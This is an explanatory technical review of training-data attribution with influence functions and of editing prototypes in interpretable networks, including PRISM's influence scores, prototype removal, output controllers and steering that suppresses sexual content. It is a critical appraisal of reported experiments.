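### What influence functions measure

An influence function estimates sensitivity without retraining the model. According to Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, the idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. The score of a training text s for a query q is

I(s, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(s)

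Here L is the loss, and its gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss for each model parameter. H is the Hessian, a square table of the second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe its curvature.

At the end of ideal training, the loss gradients from all the texts sum to zero. Extra weight on s pushes the parameters towards values that lower the loss on s. They move least in directions where the loss is sharply curved, because moving that way raises the loss on the other texts most. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the push into the distance the parameters move, and multiplying by ∇L(q) gives the effect on q's loss. A positive score means that more weight on s would lower the loss on q.

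Consider a model with two parameters whose Hessian has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The query's gradient is (1, 1), and two training texts have the gradients shown here:

| Training text | Gradient | Score without the Hessian | Score with the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10 | 10/100 = 0.1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1/1 = 1 |

Text A pushes ten times harder than B, but it pushes against a parameter that hardly moves, so B has ten times the influence.

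The condition number of a Hessian like this one is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, which is 100 here. It limits how much inverting the Hessian can magnify an error in it. Suppose an approximation gives 99.9 and 0.9 instead of 100 and 1. Each error is 0.1% of the largest entry. The score of A changes by 0.1%, but the score of B rises by 11%.

A language model's Hessian has to be approximated because it is so large. For a model with 124 million parameters, it has about 15 quadrillion entries. EK-FAC, a leading approximation, treats layers separately and replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with a product of two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the eigenvalues of that product. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the two matrices have 10 million entries instead of 5.6 trillion.

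Even an exact calculation might not predict the effect of deleting a text and retraining the model. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that the formula assumes a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train neural networks that far, and the usual corrections to the Hessian move the result further from the effect of retraining without the text.

### Influence through the prototypes

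In July 2026, Ley and colleagues went beyond the lookup and computed influence functions for the prototypes alone. There are 4,096 prototypes of 768 numbers each, so the calculation covers 3.1 million parameters instead of more than 124 million.

Leaving the Hessian aside, the cross-entropy part of the score for a query position q and a training position s simplifies to

(Σᵢ α_qi α_si) × (g_q · g_s), with g = Wᵀ(π − y)

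The sum is large when both positions activate the same prototypes. The vector g describes the error between the predicted probabilities, π, and the token that came next, marked by y. The product g_q · g_s is positive when the two errors are similar.

The "tea" and "coffee" example shows how this score distinguishes training texts that the lookup would treat alike. The model gave "coffee" 73% and "tea" 27%, and the two active prototypes had activations of 1 and 0.8. Suppose the query is the prediction of "tea", and a training text has the same context, activations and probabilities. The sum over the prototypes is 1² + 0.8² = 1.64. The third token, "sand", has a probability of about 0.5%, so the entries of g for "coffee" and "tea" are (−0.73, 0.72) when "tea" comes next and (0.27, −0.28) when "coffee" does. Multiplying the sum by the dot product of the query's g and the training text's g gives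 a score of 1.64 × 1.051 = 1.72 if the text continued with "tea" and 1.64 × (−0.399) = −0.65 if it continued with "coffee".

PRISM's actual score differs in that it computes the training text's probabilities from the prototypes alone and adds gradients from the clustering losses. More importantly, it holds the query's residual fixed. When the model runs, the residual cancels any change in a prototype, so the prediction's true sensitivity to the prototypes is zero. All of a training text's real influence passes through the transformer and the output head, which the score leaves out.

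The score estimates only how the prototypes' share of the prediction would change. Texts that cause similar errors in similar contexts probably push the rest of the network in similar directions too, so the score may still track the full sensitivity quite well, but this has to be tested.

### How the prototypes' Hessian divides

The theoretical part of the paper concerns the Hessian for the prototypes. Ley and colleagues prove that, for the reconstruction and clustering losses, it has the form

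H = η G ⊗ I + diag(B₁, …, B_K), with G = Σₜ αₜαₜᵀ

where η is a constant and αₜ is the list of all activations at position t. The entry of G for prototypes i and j adds up the products of their activations over the training positions, so it is large for prototypes that are often active together. This co-usage term comes from the reconstruction loss. When two prototypes rebuild a hidden state together, the best position for one depends on the other. The symbol ⊗ I means that the same pattern applies to every coordinate of the prototypes.

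Each block Bₖ comes from the clustering losses and involves only prototype k. If the prototype points exactly in the average direction of the hidden states that pull on it, the block is

Bₖ = Dₖ(I − qqᵀ), with Dₖ = Aₖ/‖pₖ‖²

In this formula, q is the prototype's direction and Aₖ is the weighted total of the activations that pull on it. Dₖ therefore measures how strongly clustering resists moving the prototype perpendicular to q. Clustering doesn't resist a change in length, because cosine similarity ignores length. A slightly misaligned prototype adds a correction term that can introduce negative curvature. Ley and colleagues prove that this term is small when the misalignment is small. At a misalignment of 0.1 on their scale, it is at most 1% of Dₖ.

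Their next theorem simplifies the blocks by using Dₖ for every direction, including length. After rescaling, the Hessian becomes I + M, where

M = η D^(−1/2) G D^(−1/2)

and its condition number is at most 1 plus the largest eigenvalue of M. Stronger clustering makes D larger and M smaller, which lowers this limit.

A case with two prototypes makes this easier to see. Suppose they are active together at three positions, with activations (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.9). Because the activations are almost identical, the reconstruction loss barely distinguishes moving one prototype from moving the other. G has eigenvalues of about 5.81 and 0.0034. If η is 1 and both prototypes have the same D, the condition numbers are:

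| Clustering strength D | Condition number of I + M | Condition number of M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | about 1,690 |
| 5 | 2.2 | about 1,690 |

Ley and colleagues trained models with 4,096 prototypes on TinyStories and report that the condition number of M fell from 6.18 × 10⁷ without clustering to 4.56 × 10² with the strongest clustering. However, the theorem is about I + M. As the table shows, making clustering uniformly stronger can greatly lower the condition number of I + M without changing that of M. The reported drop must therefore come from a change in how the prototypes are used together, or in how unevenly clustering constrains them.

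The starting figure is also hard to interpret. Without clustering losses, every Dₖ is zero, so computing M from its definition would mean dividing by zero. The paper doesn't explain how the value for that model was calculated.

Two other measurements support the claim better. The largest eigenvalues of M fell as clustering got stronger, and the theorem's limit depends on the largest one. Co-usage also became less concentrated. The 5% of prototypes with the most co-usage accounted for 94.6% of the total without clustering and 65.1% under strong clustering.

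The theorems apply to a narrow setting. They leave out cross-entropy, while the training text's gradient in the influence score includes it and leaves out reconstruction, so the gradient and the Hessian come from different losses. The derivation also holds the set of active prototypes fixed, although moving a prototype may change the contexts in which it is active. A well-conditioned Hessian for the prototypes doesn't make the Hessian for the transformer's weights easier to invert.

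### Scoring from a cache

At each training position, the cross-entropy gradient is non-zero only for the few active prototypes, so PRISM can store a short record of each position. The record contains the active prototypes, their activations, the token that came next and a summary of the predicted probabilities. To answer a query, PRISM computes H⁻¹∇L(q) once and combines the result with each record, without running the model on the training texts again.

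Ley and colleagues tested this on a model with 124 million parameters trained on TinyStories. They used five query contexts with four to eight target tokens each, and combined the scores of individual tokens into a ranking of training sequences.

The cached version, which reduces the Hessian to the values Dₖ, kept about 80% of the sequences in the top 5% of the full prototype-space ranking, compared with 5% for a random choice. It also came closer to the full ranking than a version that used complete prototype gradients but no Hessian, so the curvature information is useful. These results show that the cache preserves the prototype-space score, but they can't show that this score identifies the right texts.

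With its cache, PRISM was 470 times faster per query than EK-FAC on the same 20-gigabyte graphics processor. Without the cache, it was only twice as fast. Nearly all of the speedup therefore comes from preparing the training data in advance, which the time per query doesn't include.

Methods for ordinary language models can also process training data in advance. *LoRIF* (2026) describes one that stores compressed gradients. For a small GPT-2 model and 233,000 training examples, one version needed 18 minutes of preparation and then scored a batch of 487 queries in 2.9 seconds. EK-FAC took seven hours to prepare and still had to recompute gradients for each query. Comparing PRISM with a method that stores gradients would better measure its speed advantage. When Ley and colleagues compared quality at equal storage, PRISM's records preserved more of the ranking than randomly compressed EK-FAC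 gradients did.

Ley and colleagues also report that PRISM's rankings overlap substantially with EK-FAC's, and that the overlap increased when they included curvature. This is the main evidence that the prototype score reflects more than the prototypes. They treat EK-FAC as a strong reference but not as ground truth. They are right to be cautious, because in Yu and colleagues' experiments with invented facts, EK-FAC recovered 70% of the correct documents when one document taught each fact, and 45% when 50 documents did.

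The two methods can also agree because they share a weakness. Yu and colleagues point out that the cross-entropy gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The factor is 0.7 for a token predicted with 30% probability and 0.01 for one predicted with 99%. PRISM's error vector g shrinks in the same way when the prototypes alone predict the token confidently. A passage the model has memorized may therefore get a very low score, which is a serious problem for detecting copying.

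Giving a memorised passage slightly more weight in training changes almost nothing, but the model might not have produced the passage if it had never trained on it. Yu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with −log(p/(1 − p)), which removes the shrinking factor, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With both changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. PRISM could compute its scores with the same loss.

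### What a retraining test would involve

Ley and colleagues leave a retraining test to future work. They argue that explaining one particular trained model is worthwhile, and it is for a developer debugging that model. But a publisher who wants to know whether its books made a difference needs to know what would change if they were removed from the training data. Retraining also changes the transformer, which determines which prototypes become active, so a score that covers only the prototypes could easily miss part of the effect.

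A direct test would be to rank the training stories for a query with PRISM, delete the top 5%, retrain PRISM from scratch and measure how far the probability of the queried token falls. For comparison, the test would be repeated with a random 5%, with EK-FAC's top 5% and with the nearest texts from the lookup. If deleting PRISM's top 5% had no more effect than deleting the nearest texts, the gradients would be no better than text similarity at finding the stories that affect the prediction.

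*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports a small test of this kind for another method, retraining from scratch after deleting the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked training samples for four test samples. Each query needs its own deletions and retraining, so the compute required rises quickly with the number of queries.

The usual alternative is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train the model on many random subsets of the data. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of the texts it contains, and they check how well these sums predict the ranking of the retrained models' outputs. A score of 1 means the two rankings match exactly. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes this as a practical substitute for retraining the model thousands of times, leaving out one example each time.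 Each retrained model can be used for every query.

Checking attributions by retraining still takes a lot of computation. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) used 400 subsets and 20 random seeds for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which required 8,000 training runs. These runs only fine-tuned an existing model on a small collection of Wikipedia text. EK-FAC, averaged over ten models, scored 0.464. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, the fast version of *LoRIF* was less accurate, scoring 0.14 compared with 0.34 for a slower version that stored over 100 times as much data.

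Many runs are necessary because training is partly random. Two models trained on the same texts differ if the starting values or the order of the texts differ. Let λ be the variance from this randomness divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. If researchers average R runs per subset, the correlation they measure is the true one multiplied by

1 / √(1 + λ/R)

Vary and colleagues estimate λ at 0.39 for the GPT-2 model and 3.43 for an image classifier trained from scratch. With one run per subset, a perfect attribution method would score only about 0.85 on the GPT-2 model and 0.48 on the image classifier. Using two runs per subset to estimate and correct for the noise can match the accuracy of five-run averages with one-half to one-fifth as many total runs. PRISM is also trained from scratch, so its noise could be closer to the image classifier's.

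Language models also learn the same thing from many texts. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on Wikipedia and another without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two. Of roughly 660 well-supported facts that the original model knew, the new model failed on 261. So even if an attribution method correctly identified the sentences that state a fact, deleting them would often not make the model forget it.

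They then tested whether influence functions could find the removed sentences for the facts the new model had lost. At best, 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained both names. For a grammatical pattern, the choice of quantifier after "there are", up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", for example, the model may also learn from "the boy hurt his knee". Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these results may depend on chance.

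Adding up attribution scores can also fail to predict the effect of deleting several groups of texts together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which a model produces an output only if it has trained on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Deleting any single group changes nothing. Deleting groups 1 and 2 together eliminates the output, but deleting groups 1 and 3 does not. The four groups play equivalent roles, so a fair method would give them equal scores, and their sums would predict the same effect for both deletions. PRISM's lookup and its influence scores have this limitation too if someone adds up the scores of individual texts to judge a whole source.

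*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that several recent studies of large language models found only a weak match between influence estimates and the effects of reweighting or deleting data. The difficulties above may help explain this.

A tail-patch test takes much less compute than retraining. It trains the model for one more step on the highest-ranked texts and measures whether the queried output becomes more likely. In the LoRIF experiments, methods that predicted the effects of retraining well on GPT-2 also did well on this test, though hidden-state similarity fitted this trend worst. The test measures how sensitive the output is to further training on the texts, not the effect of removing them, but it would be feasible even for PRISM's largest model.

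## Changing a model's behaviour by editing prototypes

Editing prototypes seems to take less effort than correcting a model by deleting texts and retraining. If a prediction is a sum of named contributions, a person can remove a bad one by hand. In ProtoPNet, for example, someone who notices that a sparrow prototype shows only sky can set that prototype's last-layer weights to zero, so that it no longer affects any species' score.

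This is correct as arithmetic, but training fitted the remaining weights to work alongside the missing one. The encoder is also unchanged, so other prototypes may still respond to the sky.

### Removing prototypes from an image classifier

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, measured the downsides of removing prototypes. They added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and trained a ProtoPNet that learned to rely on the squares. They then asked 31 people recruited online to remove every prototype that showed only a square. Each person removed 81 prototypes on average. The table compares four ways of making the same removals.

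| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 |
| Penalise the weights and retrain the last layer | 8.4 | −0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug, which retrains the network | 93.7 | +0.8 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 |

The figure for ProtoPDebug has a standard deviation of 10.4 points, so some of its corrected models were much worse than the original. Penalising the weights can leave the "removed" prototypes with some influence. None of the methods reliably raised accuracy. The study therefore shows that people without training can remove unwanted prototypes with little effort, but not that the corrected model recognises birds better.

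Proto-RSet, the team's own method, relies on the fact that many different sets of last-layer weights fit the data almost equally well. It freezes the encoder and the prototypes and allows each prototype a weight only towards its own class. If w* is the best list of weights, the loss near it is approximately

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H is the Hessian for these weights. All the weights whose loss stays below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid around w*. To remove prototype j, the method looks for the part of the ellipsoid where wⱼ is zero.

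Suppose a species has two prototypes with a weight of 1 each, and H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere because the two usually respond to the same photographs. Setting the first weight to zero raises the loss by 0.5. Raising the second weight to 1.8 at the same time reduces that increase to 0.18, the smallest possible without the first prototype. If the limit on the increase were 0.1, Proto-RSet would therefore report that no acceptable model lacks the first prototype. In one of the real networks, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

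This warning mattered in a test on photographs of skin lesions. Donnelly and colleagues found that 10 of the network's 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet gave a warning for the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

However, the warning measures only how much the model depends on a prototype to fit the training data, so a strong shortcut would trigger it too. The tenth prototype might represent useful skin around the lesion or a habit of the clinic that took the photographs, and test images from the same collection can't show which.

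### Keeping a shortcut from coming back

If someone retrains the encoder after removing a prototype, the network may learn the same shortcut again. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, designed ProtoPDebug to prevent this. A user looks at the training images that activate each prototype most and marks any match that rests on something irrelevant. The method cuts out the marked region, encodes it and adds it to a list of forbidden examples. Further training then includes a forgetting loss:

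(1/v) Σ_y max s(p, f), over prototypes p of class y and forbidden examples f for that class

Here v is the number of classes and s is the similarity score. The loss penalises the closest match between a class's prototypes and its forbidden examples. A second loss rewards prototypes for staying similar to examples the user has approved.

One marked example can therefore affect every image with the same shortcut. In a test on five bird species, with squares added to the photographs of three, marking one example of each square was enough for the network to match one trained on clean photographs. An older method did not reach that level even with outlines of the relevant pixels for every training image.

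Natural shortcuts were harder to remove. After a user barred the network from using tree branches to identify one species, it began to rely on a chain in the photographs, so the user had to correct it again.

The most realistic test used chest X-rays, with training and test images from different collections. Debugging raised the F1 score for detecting COVID-19 from 0.26 to 0.54. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. If the reported score is for the COVID-19 class alone, labelling every test image as COVID-19 would give 0.51.

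### Editing prototypes to suit people

Users can also change prototypes that are merely hard to understand. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2024) presents R3, a method that uses 500 human ratings of prototype matches to train a second network to predict such ratings. The raters mainly judged how much of the highlighted region lay on the bird. R3 uses the predicted ratings to move poor prototypes towards better patches or replace them.

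With a VGG-19 encoder, these manual edits alone lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 50.4%, because the rest of the network was still adapted to the old prototypes. Accuracy exceeded its original level only after retraining, which raised it to 79.6%.

In text classifiers, a user can write a new prototype. The interactive version of Proto-Trex by Friedrich and colleagues lets users remove, add, shorten or replace prototypes, then retrains the classification layer. In one example, a user replaced a long complaint about customer service with "They offer a bad service." Accuracy on restaurant reviews was 93.6% before the change and 93.8% after.

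The new prototype is easier to read, but the stable accuracy suggests that the user changed the explanation more than the model's behaviour. Bontempelli and colleagues add that this method has no forgetting loss, so an unwanted prototype could return with further training.

All of these methods depend on people judging prototypes correctly. Elhadri and colleagues warn that feedback can reduce accuracy when a useful feature looks wrong to a person, and that prototypes which mix several concepts are hard to judge. A malicious user could also corrupt the model.

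### Correcting a language model's answers

Deleting a prototype from PRISM would not change its predictions, because the residual compensates for the missing prototype. Ley and colleagues therefore leave the model unchanged and add a correction to its output.

Their first application is multiple-choice questions. The language model gives each possible answer a score, and a small linear model, called a controller, adjusts that score according to which prototypes are active. They fitted a separate controller for each task, using the 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu. For comparison, they fitted similar controllers to the features of a sparse autoencoder. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the change in brackets.

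| Task | PRISM | With prototype controller | With autoencoder controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41.86 | 43.24 (+1.38) | 43.37 (+1.51) |
| OpenBookQA | 35.20 | 37.20 (+2.00) | 34.20 (−1.00) |
| ARC-Challenge | 30.38 | 31.50 (+1.12) | 29.44 (−0.94) |
| ARC-Easy | 54.88 | 61.27 (+6.39) | 56.58 (+1.70) |
| Mean | 40.58 | 43.30 (+2.72) | 40.90 (+0.32) |

More than half of the total gain comes from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The mean gain on the other three tasks is 1.5 points. The OpenBookQA test has 500 questions, so a gain of two points there means ten more correct answers, which could easily be chance. On HellaSwag, the autoencoder did slightly better than the prototypes.

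The mean also leaves out tasks with two possible answers, on which neither kind of controller gave consistent gains. Three of the seven tests used elsewhere in the paper are of this kind. If the average gain on those three were zero, the mean over all seven would be about 1.6 points.

The controllers were trained on questions from each task's training set, while the original scores came from a model that had been given no examples of the task, so some improvement is unsurprising. A fairer test of the architecture would fit a similar linear correction to the dense baseline. The autoencoder was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on 10 million tokens, while the prototypes were trained on 10 billion.

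The main advantage of the controllers is that a person can inspect what they changed. For example, when asked what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb, the model chose "white light". The controller changed the answer to "heat" by weakening a prototype for colours and strengthening two for electricity and heat. Training passages near the strengthened prototypes explain that incandescent bulbs turn much of their electricity into heat.

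In another of the paper's three examples, the controller strengthened one of the same prototypes and again changed the answer to "heat", this time for a question about animals that release liquid from their skin. Both new answers are correct, but the controller may just have learned that "heat" is often the correct answer in this set of questions. Testing it on questions where "heat" is a plausible but wrong answer would help show whether this is the case.

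### Suppressing sexual content

The second application changes the text that PRISM writes. At each position, Ley and colleagues add the following correction to the logits:

g Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ), summed over a chosen group of prototypes

Here aᵢ is the prototype's cosine similarity to the hidden state, or zero if the similarity is negative, and Wpᵢ is the prototype's logit signature. A positive strength g promotes the group's topic, and a negative g suppresses it.

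To suppress sexual content, the researchers searched the top tokens of every signature for keywords and flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes, including some for ordinary language about gender. They then generated 50,000 pairs of texts, one with suppression and one without, from prompts meant to elicit sexual content. Another language model scored each text from 0 to 2.

With g = −5, the mean score for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154. The score for writing quality barely changed, from 1.010 to 1.003, although a score of 1 means the text is understandable but awkward or repetitive.

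| Score without suppression | Number of texts | Scored 0 with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,170 | 15,110 |
| 1 | 32,275 | 26,754 |
| 2 | 555 | 475 |

A score of 1 covers restrained writing about sexuality, including clinical and policy discussion, and only a score of 2 indicates explicit content. Texts with a score of 1 account for 97% of the original mean, so the main result mostly shows that PRISM wrote less about sexuality in general. Someone who wanted to block explicit stories but keep health information might consider much of this reduction a side effect.

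None of the 555 explicit texts still scored 2 after suppression. Part of this fall may be a selection effect, because any change that alters the text will tend to lower the highest scores. Suppressing 86 randomly chosen prototypes at the same strength would show how much of the effect is specific to the flagged ones.

### Removing a contribution or pushing against it

A strength of −1 would be enough to cancel an active prototype's contribution. At −5, the correction removes the contribution and then subtracts it four more times. In the earlier example with logits of 3 for "tea", 4 for "coffee" and −1 for "sand", one prototype contributed 0, 4 and −4:

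| Strength g | "tea" | "coffee" | "sand" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −5 | 3 | −16 | 19 |

At −5, "sand" becomes almost certain because the prototype had counted against it. Real signatures cover tens of thousands of tokens, so the effect is usually less absurd, but it works the same way. Ley and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to −20 and found that sexual content kept falling as suppression increased. Writing quality held steady down to −5 but dropped sharply at −20.

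The correction also includes every flagged prototype with a positive similarity to the hidden state, even if it is not among the 32 active prototypes that explain the prediction. A prototype outside those 32 contributed nothing to the original prediction, so even a strength of −1 pushes in the direction opposite to that prototype.

Because the output head is linear, the whole correction is equivalent to subtracting 5 Σ aᵢpᵢ from the final hidden state. Researchers already steer ordinary language models by adding or subtracting vectors. PRISM adds a ready-made set of labelled vectors with training passages attached. Comparing it with ordinary steering, or with a simple penalty on the keywords themselves, would show whether its prototypes work better.

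### Suppression and unlearning

Ley and colleagues make the stronger claim that suppression amounts to "removing the impact of given data subsets" while the model is running. Their experiment does not support a claim this strong. Suppression changes none of the model's weights, and the texts that shaped the flagged prototypes also shaped the transformer and the output head. The model may have learned grammar, medical facts and the names of hospitals from a text about sexual health, and most of that text's tokens probably activate prototypes that nobody flagged.

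Some of the knowledge remains in the model. The method subtracts a prototype's signature only when the hidden state resembles that prototype, so it relies on the transformer still recognising sexual contexts. Anyone with the model's weights can also leave out the correction and restore the original behaviour.

This may not matter to a company that wants its chatbot to avoid a subject, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants their data removed. Machine unlearning, the field that studies such removal, aims for a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the data. Some other designs reserve separate parameters for each data source during training, so that a developer can later switch off those for a particular source.

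To test whether suppression removes the knowledge, researchers could retrain PRISM without the sexual texts, using several random starting points, and compare these models with the suppressed one. If the knowledge is gone, both kinds of model should give similar probabilities to sexual and neutral passages, including euphemisms and facts that avoid the flagged vocabulary. Researchers could also train both kinds briefly on a few of the excluded texts, with the suppression still in place. If the suppressed model recovered its old abilities much faster, it had kept the knowledge.
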